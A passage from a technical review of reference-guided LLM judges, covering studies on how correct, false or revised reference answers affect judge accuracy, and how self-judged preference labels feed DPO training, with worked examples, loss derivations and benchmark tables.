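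Krumdick and colleagues corrected these references and added 160 questions on business and finance, with answers by human experts. They collected answers to all 200 questions from six models, and three annotators judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers then gave LLM judges pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and also recorded whether each judge could answer the question itself.

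The table gives the judges' agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
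| Qwen-2.5-7B | correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

A self-written reference helped these judges on questions they could answer and hurt them on questions they could not. This limits how far we can generalize Zheng and colleagues' earlier success with self-written solutions, which was on arithmetic that GPT-4 could do on its own. An average over all questions can hide the harm if the judge answers most of them correctly.

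Human-written references helped most on questions the judge could not answer, where they raised GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators from 0.30 to 0.83. Given human-written references, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with the annotators more closely than GPT-4o did when given model-written references.

Krumdick and colleagues also tested deliberately wrong references and references unrelated to the question. Judges given a wrong reference rejected many correct answers. Unrelated references did not have this effect, and a slightly wrong reference was sometimes worse than an unrelated one or none at all. This is likely because judges can easily recognise and ignore an unrelated text, while a worked solution with one missing minus sign looks trustworthy.

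GPT-4o references that people had verified as correct worked nearly as well as human-written ones. Krumdick and colleagues therefore advise developers to at least verify their references, which takes less work than writing them. However, judges approved their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers, and this bias was especially large when the judge had also written the reference. The bias matters for self-judging, where every answer comes from the judge's own model, and is a reason to take references from another source.

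### Judges that override the reference

Judges do not always follow a reference they disagree with. Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges point out that a reference was wrong and then grade the answer correctly. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced true references with false ones to measure how often judges depart from the reference they are given.

They started from questions with short factual answers. One asks what Iceland is made up of a series of, and the original reference is "volcanoes". The swapped reference is "glaciers". The researchers also generated a full-sentence answer to fit each reference, which gives four pairings:

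| | Answer: volcanoes | Answer: glaciers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: volcanoes | should accept | should reject |
| Reference: glaciers | should reject | should accept |

The judge's task is to grade the answer against the reference, whatever it knows about Iceland. Its accuracy with the original references, $\text{ACC}^{o}$, is the average over the top row for all questions, and its accuracy with the swapped references, $\text{ACC}^{s}$, is the average over the bottom row. The accuracy gap is

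$$\text{gap} = \text{ACC}^{o} - \text{ACC}^{s}$$

A judge that relied only on the reference would have a gap of zero.

"Glaciers" is a plausible swap, a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. In a random swap, the false reference is the answer to another question in the same dataset that has the same type of answer, such as a person or a number. For example, one random swap gives Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* as Bing Russell instead of the tiger Shere Khan. The results below are for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions, where judges had the most trouble.

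| Judge | Original references | Swapped references | Gap | Accepted answers that matched the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 | 30.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 14.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 42.3 | 18.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B with thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 98.8% |

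GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about what guessing would give, because it rejected most answers whether they matched the false reference or contradicted it. It accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the reference and correctly rejected 85.5% of those that contradicted it. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, accepted the true answer more than half the time, even though the reference contradicted it.

The gaps were smaller with plausible swaps. GPT-4o's fell from 48.7 to 22.0 points on SciQ.

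Further tests suggest that judges override a reference when it contradicts an answer they are confident in. Gaps were larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. They were small for facts that change quickly, which models are less certain about from training. The gap almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues selected questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference.

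This last result also suggests that disagreement alone does not make a judge reject a reference. The judge disagreed with the original reference on these questions, yet it graded about as accurately with that reference as with its own answer. Some of the disagreements were mild, though. For a word meaning the separation of church and state, the dataset's reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism".

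Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not remove the problem. Their results support this for model size, since Qwen-2.5-32B had a larger gap than Qwen-2.5-7B. But GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets, and letting Qwen-3-30B think before answering reduced its gap on SciQ from 49.3 to 13.8 points. The failure mainly affects older and smaller judges that answer without extended reasoning. Shi and colleagues used judges of this kind to label training pairs.

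Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only a little. Explicitly telling it to grade by the reference alone reduced its gap on SciQ's random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to write out its reasoning first raised that gap to 66.2 but reduced the gap on plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8. The researchers read 50 cases in which written reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had relied on its own knowledge. In the *Jungle Book* case, it wrote that Bing Russell was wrong and Shere Khan was right, so it rejected an answer that matched its reference exactly.

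### Whether a judge should follow the reference

Lee and colleagues count every override as an error, which is appropriate for grading by a fixed key. But a developer collecting preference labels wants the better answer to win. All of the swapped references were false, so a judge that rejected "Bing Russell" was right about the book, and in training that override would prevent a bad label.

A judge that trusts its own answer over the reference does harm when its answer is wrong, because a correct reference then doesn't help it. The judge cannot tell from the disagreement alone which answer is wrong.

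Whether a judge should follow the reference or its own answer depends on how often each is right. Suppose references are correct on 95% of questions and the judge on 70%, and their errors are independent. Only the reference is right on 28.5% of questions (0.95 × 0.30), and only the judge on 3.5% (0.05 × 0.70). When exactly one of them is right, it is the reference 89% of the time, so the judge should follow it. If 15 in 40 references are faulty, as Krumdick and colleagues found in MT-Bench, that figure falls to 42%, and the judge would do better to use its own answer. If the judge is as accurate as the reference's author, the figure is 50%, which is one reason strong judges gain little from references written by similarly accurate models.

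Krumdick and colleagues' results are encouraging because judges made good use of correct references on questions they had answered wrong themselves. Those references may have been easier to accept than Lee and colleagues' swapped references, which were only names, numbers and terms, because they contained complete worked solutions that a judge can follow and check.

Neither study establishes how a judge labels ordinary chat answers when the reference is false. Lee and colleagues tested only factual questions and had judges grade one answer at a time. GPT-4o rejected both the true answer and the one that matched the false reference, so we can't tell which it would have picked from a pair. In RefEval, the judge is told that the reference is correct, which may also discourage it from overriding a false one.

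Checking references becomes more important as judges follow them more closely, because errors in the references then produce more wrong labels. On SciQ, GPT-5 accepted 98.8% of the false answers that matched a false reference. A developer who replaces GPT-4o with such a judge gets the full benefit of good references but loses the protection GPT-4o gave by resisting bad ones.

### One reference for many good answers

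A correct reference can still lead to a wrong label. Suppose one output is a tenant's email to the landlord that includes a photo of the dripping tap and offers to leave a key with a neighbour, while the reference output has neither and offers evening times instead. A judge using RefEval could treat the photo and the key offer as extra content and choose a plainer email that offers evenings, although many landlords would find the photo and the key more useful.

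Zhang and colleagues use the term "one-to-many problem" for cases where a prompt has many good answers. They compared judges' ratings with human ratings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For story endings, adding a human-written reference lowered the correlation from 0.24 to 0.18 for a GPT-4 judge and from 0.26 to 0.09 for a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B judge. In translation, where good answers resemble one another, human references raised GPT-4's correlation from 0.35 to 0.41.

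Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the references were to the texts under evaluation. The translation references scored 65 and the story references scored 13. Similarity explains only part of the pattern, because references for sentences that describe structured data scored 59 and still did not help. Lyu and colleagues' results fit the general pattern, since human-written references made their best judge less accurate on brainstorming and open questions.

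### Voting over several references

One remedy is to use more references. Shi and colleagues obtained them from five models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet. The judge compares the same two answers once with each reference, and the majority verdict becomes the label.

| Number of references | Average accuracy of the 11 judges |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81.4% |
| 2 (simulated) | 81.8% |
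| 3 | 82.2% |
| 5 | 82.3% |

Using three references instead of one raised the score by 0.8 points, and using five added only another 0.1. The single-reference score is higher than the 79.1% that RefEval reached with GPT-4o's references, apparently because it comes from the best single source. Each reference requires a full round of judging, so using five takes five times as much judging as using one.

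The gain from voting also depends on the dataset. Compared with using GPT-4o's references alone, voting added 1.7 points on the natural LLMBar pairs and 1.1 on summaries, but it made almost no difference on MT-Bench or the adversarial LLMBar pairs.

Putting three references into one prompt worked less well than using one. On four datasets, the judges averaged 78.2% with a single GPT-4o reference, 76.2% when asked which answer was more similar to the three references overall, and 74.8% when asked which best matched any one of them. The last prompt scored lowest even though it seems better suited to questions with many good answers, since a good answer has to resemble only one reference. Small judges may struggle with long prompts, or the prompt may have favored bad answers that happened to resemble one of the three references. Both three-reference prompts are also worded differently from RefEval,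 so the number of references may not be the only cause.

Voting across several references can remove the effect of an error or an odd choice in one of them, but it helps less when a good answer is unusual. If four reference emails offer evening times and one offers a key, a new email that offers a key may still lose by four votes to one.

### Rewriting the reference to fit the answers

RevisEval, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, creates a new reference from the answers under evaluation. It has two steps:

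1. A language model revises an answer to correct its faults, given the instruction and the evaluation criteria. For a pair, it revises one answer chosen at random and can consult the other, with a warning that the other may also contain mistakes.
2. The judge uses the revised text as the reference when it scores the answer or compares the pair.

For the email with the photo and the key, the reviser might correct a date and shorten a sentence but keep both offers. Because the new reference would also contain the offers, the judge would no longer mark the email down for them.

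In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the task is to name the word group that "Happy, Joyful" belongs to. People preferred the second answer, "Emotions", to the first, "Happy -> Emotions", which leaves out one of the words. GPT-4's own answer was that the words are synonyms. With that as its reference, the GPT-4 judge faulted both answers for not mentioning synonyms and picked the first. With the revised reference, "Emotions", it picked the second.

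Zhang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 judge on three sets of pairs. GPT-4 also wrote the fixed references and made the revisions.

| Dataset | No reference | Fixed reference | Revised reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | 70.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| LLMBar | 72.6% | 79.9% | 79.0% |

On AlpacaFarm, which has many open-ended instructions, the fixed reference made the judge worse and the revised one made it better. On LLMBar, where an instruction usually has one right answer, the fixed reference worked slightly better than the revised one. Human references had lowered GPT-4's correlation with human ratings of stories, and revision raised it to 0.25, just above its level without a reference.

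Extra computation does not explain RevisEval's gains. When GPT-4 judged each pair three times without a reference and took a majority vote, it reached 74.9% on LLMBar, compared with 79.0% for RevisEval. Revised references also made GPT-4 less sensitive to answer order. Its verdicts on LLMBar flipped when the answers were swapped on 17.9% of pairs without a reference, 11.2% with a fixed reference and 7.9% with a revised one.

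Most of a weak judge's gain comes from simply having a good reference. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B judge rose from 59.9% to 68.8% with GPT-4's fixed references and to 70.4% with GPT-4's revisions. It reached only 65.9% when a Llama model wrote the revisions, so revision still requires a capable model.

A revised reference is also less independent of the answers being judged than a fixed one. The "Emotions" reference was identical to one of the two answers, so the reviser had in effect already decided which was right. If a reviser overlooks a wrong date in an email, the date ends up in the reference and the judge treats it as confirmed. An author who never saw the answers, as in Zheng and colleagues' arithmetic test, cannot copy mistakes from them.

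Revising the reference for each pair of answers takes more work when a developer needs many labels. Five answers to one instruction form ten pairs, so the developer would need ten revised references, but would have to write and check a fixed reference only once.

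## From the judge's choices to a trained model

Shi and colleagues use one fixed reference for each instruction when they collect labels for training. They start from two small models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, and Qwen2.5-7B, which they first fine-tuned on the open Tulu 3 instruction data. The instructions come from UltraFeedback, a public collection that researchers often use to compare preference methods. The procedure is the same for both models:

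1. DeepSeek-V3 writes one reference output for each of 60,000 instructions, at a total cost of about $40.
2. The small model learns to reproduce these references through supervised fine-tuning, in two epochs (passes through the data).
3. The fine-tuned model writes five answers to each instruction, at a temperature of 0.8. This setting keeps some randomness in the choice of tokens, so the five answers differ.
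4. The same fine-tuned model acts as the judge. Using the RefEval prompt and the reference, it compares all ten pairs of answers.
5. Each answer receives a score, which is the average of its results against the other four.
6. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become the preference pair, and the other three drop out.
7. DPO trains the fine-tuned model on these pairs for one epoch.

Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the references before preference optimisation works better than preference optimisation alone. They report 883,000 training instances for fine-tuning, far more than the 60,000 references. The larger figure probably refers to Qwen's earlier training on the Tulu 3 data, which followed the same recipe.

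The researchers count 600,000 judgments in step 4, one for each pair, so they seem not to have swapped the answer order for the training labels, although they did when they measured judge accuracy. If so, a judge that favours the first answer adds errors to the labels that a second pass with the order swapped would have exposed.

### One instruction, ten comparisons

Suppose the fine-tuned model writes five emails to the landlord, and the judge compares them with the four-sentence reference beside it.

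| Email | Content | Beats | Wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right facts, asks for a visit this week, offers two evenings | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Right facts, but no times for a visit | 3, 5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Right facts, plus a paragraph on tenants' rights | 4, 5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Neat and short, but dates the leak to Sunday | 2, 5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Complains about a radiator and never asks for a repair | none | 0 | 0.00 |

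The judge mistakenly picked Email 4, which has the wrong day, over Email 2. Its verdicts on the middle three emails form a cycle in which 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 2. None of this affects the training pair, which is Email 1 (preferred) and Email 5 (rejected).

The label would also stay the same if the judge got the direct comparison between those two emails wrong. Email 1 would then have three wins and Email 5 one, and they would still finish first and last. A label based on ten comparisons can be more reliable than any single comparison if the mistakes are unrelated. If the judge simply picks the longer email each time, the longest one wins all four of its comparisons, and averaging does not correct the error.

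### What DPO does with the pair

DPO first measures how far training has changed the probability of an answer $y$ to the instruction $x$. This is the answer's log-ratio:

$$\Delta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

For a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

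Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training assigns to the whole answer. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from the reference policy, which here is a frozen copy of the model from the end of step 2. $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward model's formula, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss does not include DeepSeek-V3's email, which was used only to help decide which answer is $y_w$.

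Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the usual reinforcement learning objective, which is to earn a high reward $r$ while paying a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference policy. The best possible policy under that objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to an instruction, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining difference into the reward model's loss produces the DPO loss. The language model's own probabilities thereby take the place of a separate reward model.

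At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical. Both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for Email 1 and −3 for Email 5. The model now gives Email 1 about 7.4 times its original probability and Email 5 about a twentieth. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin, which is the number that goes into $\sigma$, is

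$$0.1 \times [2 - (-3)] = 0.5$$

Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, so DPO can reduce its loss even while both answers become less likely.

With $\beta = 0.005$, the original changes of +2 and −3 would produce a margin of only 0.025 and a loss of 0.68, so training would keep widening the margin. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference policy. Shi and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.1 and compared each training method at its best setting.

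### What a wrong label costs

Suppose answer A really is better than answer B. Let $m$ be the current margin in favour of A, and let $g = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(B \mid x)$, the direction in which to move the model's weights to make A more likely relative to B. Under the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues give, a correct label moves the weights in proportion to $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,g$, and a reversed label moves them the opposite way, in proportion to $-\beta\,\sigma(m)\,g$.

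At the first step $m = 0$, so $\sigma(-m)$ and $\sigma(m)$ are both one half and the two orderings carry equal weight. If the label is right with probability $p$, the expected movement is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[p - (1-p)\big]\,g = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(2p-1)\,g$$

Each wrong label cancels a right one, so the expected training signal is proportional to $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the judge's accuracy. A judge that guesses has $p = 0.5$ and provides no signal on average. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 72.3% with the reference-free prompt to 77.5% with RefEval, so $2p - 1$ rises from 0.446 to 0.550. This gain of about five points in accuracy strengthens the expected training signal by about 23%.

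That percentage illustrates the scale of the effect but does not predict the result. The two accuracies are for the original Llama-3-8B, judging test pairs with GPT-4o's references. During training, the judge is the fine-tuned version, which compares its own answers using DeepSeek-V3's references. Each final label also combines ten comparisons.

After the first step, the two orderings no longer have equal weight. The expected movement becomes $\beta\,(p - \sigma(m))\,g$, which shrinks to zero when $\sigma(m) = p$. If the judge's errors are random, DPO still learns the right preference but stops at a margin of about 0.96 for a judge with 72.3% accuracy and 1.24 for one with 77.5%. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives the same limit for human raters who disagree. A judge that errs at random 22.5% of the time has the same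 effect on DPO as a population in which 22.5% of people prefer the other answer.

Errors also raise the amount of data that training needs. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied labels that flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, which equals $1-p$ here. They proved an upper bound on the trained model's shortfall from the best policy, and it grows in proportion to

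$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Since $1-2\varepsilon = 2p-1$, a 72.3% judge needs about one and a half times as many pairs as a 77.5% judge for the same guarantee. The proof covers a simplified type of model and a corrected form of DPO, which subtracts part of the loss that the pair would have with its label reversed. The correction requires an estimate of $\varepsilon$, and Shi and colleagues use standard DPO without it.

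Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that learning in GRPO depends on the rate at which a checker accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. For a checker that is right with probability $p$ on both kinds, this difference is again $2p-1$. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. Its accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

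Rad and colleagues conclude that, above zero, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. Their main analysis leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports that, with a fixed penalty, the weaker signal also leaves the model at a worse end point. This result is more relevant to DPO, which has such a penalty built in and whose margin stops growing for the same reason.

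### Errors that point the same way

The $2p-1$ rule assumes that every pair has the same chance of a wrong label, whatever the answers contain. Real judges make more mistakes on some kinds of pairs than on others. Suppose the better answer is the shorter one in a fifth of pairs, and a judge labels only 27.5% of those pairs correctly but 90% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 77.5%. On that fifth, however, $2p-1$ is −0.45, so training pushes the model away from the better answer and towards the longer one, and adding more pairs of this kind strengthens the effect.

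In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues after reversing some of the labels. In one version they chose which labels to reverse at random, and in the other they chose by the answers' length, which created a bias towards short answers. They measured how often the margin inside the DPO loss favoured the right answer on test pairs.

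When the researchers reversed 20% or more of the labels by length, Dr. DPO, a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels, ranked fewer test pairs correctly than standard DPO did. Their own method gives less weight to pairs whose margin shrinks sharply when the model's parameters change slightly in an unfavourable direction. This method lost accuracy gradually and remained more accurate than the others. Two equally accurate judges can therefore produce different models, depending on which pairs they get wrong.

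A single correction for all pairs cannot fix such errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a loss that uses a separate error probability for each pair. A pair with a 50% chance of a wrong label has no influence on training, and above 50% the model is trained toward the response that the label rejected. The loss works only as well as those probabilities can be estimated.

References can remove some systematic errors and introduce others. RefEval's rule against extra content counteracts a preference for long answers. But if DeepSeek-V3's email had dated the leak to Sunday, the same false date would have affected all ten comparisons, and Email 4 might have won.

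### Why the model writes both answers

Both emails in the training pair come from the model that DPO then trains, so the pair is on-policy. Shi and colleagues chose on-policy pairs because earlier studies had found that they produce better models than fixed datasets written by other models. Rafailov and colleagues also recommend drawing pairs from the reference policy. When a dataset comes from an unknown model, they first fine-tune their own model on the dataset's preferred answers to reduce the mismatch between the two.

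On-policy pairs contain the model's own faults. If the model tends to add a lecture on tenants' rights, some of its five emails will have one, and training on the label can make such lectures less likely. Lowering the probability of a mistake the model never makes achieves little. Using DeepSeek-V3's email itself as the preferred answer would lose this advantage on the preferred side of the pair, because the model didn't write that email.

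However, the pairs are on-policy only at the start, because all 300,000 answers were generated before DPO and the model changes during training. Chen and colleagues tracked how often a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, and how often its new answers beat a baseline. The two measures rose together while the model was close to the reference policy, but once it had moved too far, one tended to rise as the other fell. After that point, a closer fit to the old pairs is no longer a sign of better writing, which is a reason to stop early or sample new answers.

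Chen and colleagues also found that DPO rarely reverses an order that the reference policy has wrong. Most of the public models they tested gave the preferred answer the higher probability on fewer than 60% of pairs. The loss can fall while the order stays wrong. In the worked example, the log-ratios of +2 and −3 narrow the gap between the two emails by 5. If the frozen copy's log-probability for Email 5 was 8 higher than for Email 1, the trained model's is still 3 higher, yet the loss has fallen to 0.47. Yuan, Yu and colleagues, in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction", because the gradient fades while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. They propose treating the reference policy as neutral on such pairs.

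This matters less for the landlord email than it may seem, because the goal is for the model to write a better email next time. Ranking two particular emails by their probability is a poor measure of quality, since a long answer usually has a lower total probability than a short one just because it contains more tokens.

### Earlier models that judged themselves

Self-judging in this form goes back to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which Yuan, Pang and colleagues set out to replace the frozen reward model with a judge that improves along with the model it trains. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer, which they checked against human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new instruction and scored them out of 5 without a reference, averaging three scores for each. The highest-scoring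 and lowest-scoring answers became a DPO pair, unless their scores were equal.

The researchers trained the model on 3,964 such pairs, had the new version produce 6,942 more, and trained again. Its AlpacaEval win rate, without length correction, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings also improved, but the model made no progress in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. A reference output adds information from outside this loop.

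*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, in which the model compares its own judgments and learns from the better ones. The researchers thought self-rewarding levels off because it trains the model to write better responses but neglects its ability to judge them. Four rounds of training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without training on judgments reached 35.5%.

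Their judge also systematically overrated long answers, so picking the answers with the highest and lowest scores made the model's answers longer with every round. They therefore chose the shortest answer among those with scores near the top, and rejected the longest among those near the bottom.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) extends self-judging to the individual steps of mathematical solutions. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) finds that the preferred and rejected answers become increasingly alike over repeated rounds, which leaves DPO little to learn from. It proposes combining answers from past, present and future versions of the model.

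In 2026 researchers studied whether such loops can continue. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a theory of iterative self-rewarding, though its reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer, with no grading prompt. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), rewards of this general kind, drawn only from the model itself, eventually led to collapse however the researchers tuned the training. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer produced very short answers, and rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetitive ones. Majority voting among the model's answers lasted longer before it degraded.

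Shi and colleagues run a single round, and their judge uses text from outside the model, so these results do not apply directly to their method. A reference stays the same as the model changes, which might make repeated rounds more stable. However, the model might also have less and less to learn once its answers resemble the reference.

### How far "self-improvement" fits

Shi and colleagues call their method "semi-self-improvement", which is more accurate than their description of it as needing no external human or AI feedback. The model under training makes every comparison, so the preference labels do not come from an outside judge. But the information behind those labels comes partly from DeepSeek-V3, whose answers the model imitates in step 2 and then uses as the standard for judging in step 4.

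Yuan and colleagues' loop also relied on outside help, since it began with human answers and human rankings. But they used only a few thousand examples, to start a process that they hoped would eventually exceed human feedback. Shi and colleagues used 60,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, one for each training instruction, and their judge penalises anything that goes beyond those answers. This procedure is suited to catching up with DeepSeek-V3, and neither of their trained models reached its level on the two benchmarks.

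Much of this process is distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. Ordinary distillation gives the model good answers to imitate. The judging stage also identifies faults in the model's own answers, which imitation cannot do. After fine-tuning, the model also improved when it judged without references, so part of the gain comes from its own ability to tell better answers from worse.

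If people wrote the references, the method would depend on human demonstrations instead of a stronger model, but it would still not need human preference labels.

### What the labels cost

A developer could instead have a reward model score the same answers. Shi and colleagues compare their method with ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, about the size of their judges.

| | Reference-guided self-judge | Trained reward model |
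|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | 60,000 references (about $40) | preference labels and a training run |
| Answers to sample | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Judgments | 600,000 comparisons | 300,000 scores |
| Text in each judgment | directions, instruction, reference, two answers | instruction, one answer |

The two methods differ more in computation than in the number of judgments. Suppose an instruction has 100 tokens, the RefEval directions 300, and each answer or reference 400. One comparison then takes 1,600 tokens of input and one score takes 500. Over the whole dataset, the comparisons take 960 million tokens and the scores 150 million, a ratio of about six to one. Comparing each pair in both orders would double the tokens for comparisons. But the directions, instruction and reference are the same in all ten prompts for an instruction, so a system that processes them once and reuses the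 result would avoid almost half of the computation.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of answers. Ten answers per instruction would need 45 comparisons but only ten scores. With five answers, a judge that never erred could find the best and worst in six of the ten comparisons, so the other four only limit the effect of mistakes. Scoring each of the five answers against the reference would halve the number of judgments, but Shi and colleagues found single scores less accurate. Either five or ten judgments is small compared with the 77 per instruction in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, where the model sampled seven answers and judged each one 11 times.

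Asking DeepSeek-V3 to make the comparisons itself would probably give more accurate labels, but it would take 600,000 calls to the large model, each with a longer prompt. Writing the references takes 60,000 calls, and they let a smaller judge reuse DeepSeek-V3's knowledge.

Not having to train a reward model saves a developer little if a suitable one already exists. ArmoRM is available to download, and anyone who uses it pays only for the scores. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, the ArmoRM version also started from the model fine-tuned on references, so both versions included the $40 cost. The reference-guided judge has the advantage in a specialised field or language for which nobody has collected preference labels, but a general model may not write dependable references there. If experts had to write them at ten minutes each, 60,000 references would take 10,000 hours.

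## Results against supervised fine-tuning and a trained reward model

Shi and colleagues raised their two models' benchmark scores by 32 to 56 points with about $40 worth of reference outputs. Most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning on the references. Adding the references to the judge's prompt contributed only the last 2 to 6 points.

In the table, "Llama" is Llama-3-8B-Instruct and "Qwen" is Qwen2.5-7B after its earlier fine-tuning on the Tulu 3 data. ArmoRM is the trained reward model. The reported intervals are in brackets.

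| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 (24.8–25.3) | 27.1 (25.3–28.8) | 14.4 (14.3–14.6) | 23.4 (21.3–25.5) |
| DPO with ArmoRM, no references | 49.2 (48.7–49.7) | 40.4 (38.0–42.8) | 32.6 (32.3–32.9) | 58.6 (56.3–61.2) |
| SFT on references | 53.9 (53.4–54.5) | 42.2 (40.1–44.5) | 48.8 (48.3–49.3) | 56.5 (54.2–58.6) |
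| SFT, then DPO with reference-free self-judge | 67.5 (66.8–68.2) | 53.8 (51.6–56.4) | 65.1 (64.5–65.8) | 71.8 (69.7–73.9) |
| SFT, then DPO with reference-guided self-judge | 73.1 (72.4–73.8) | 58.7 (55.9–61.3) | 70.0 (69.3–70.7) | 74.1 (71.7–76.1) |
| SFT, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 (73.2–74.6) | 58.6 (57.9–59.3) | 66.8 (66.1–67.5) | 72.2 (70.0–74.3) |

GPT-4 Turbo, the usual judge for AlpacaEval, scored that benchmark. For Arena-Hard, the researchers replaced the original judges with GPT-4o, so those scores can be compared with one another but not with the Arena-Hard scores in most other papers.

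Both finished models score well above earlier models built from the same starting points. The developers of SimPO, a variant of DPO, had trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same instructions with ArmoRM's labels. Their model scored 51.6 on AlpacaEval and 36.2 on Arena-Hard, both lower than the scores from SFT on the references alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba post-trained, scored 29.9 and 58.0.

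### What each step adds

| Step | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on references | +28.9 | +15.1 | +34.4 | +33.1 |
| DPO with reference-free self-judge | +13.6 | +11.6 | +16.3 | +15.3 |
| References added to the judge's prompt | +5.6 | +4.9 | +4.9 | +2.3 |
| References' share of the gain over SFT | 29% | 30% | 23% | 13% |

Shi and colleagues emphasise the gain over SFT, which averages 20.2 points on AlpacaEval and 17.1 on Arena-Hard. Most of that gain comes from preference optimisation with a self-judge, which also works without references. Including references in the judge's prompt adds 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard, averaged over the two models.

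These figures may understate how much a reference helps a judge, because the "reference-free" judge had already trained on the references. During SFT, it trained twice on DeepSeek-V3's answer to each instruction, and it then compared its own answers to the same instructions. When it judges two emails to the landlord, the DeepSeek-V3 email from its training may partly influence its choice. Using different instructions for SFT and DPO would have avoided this.

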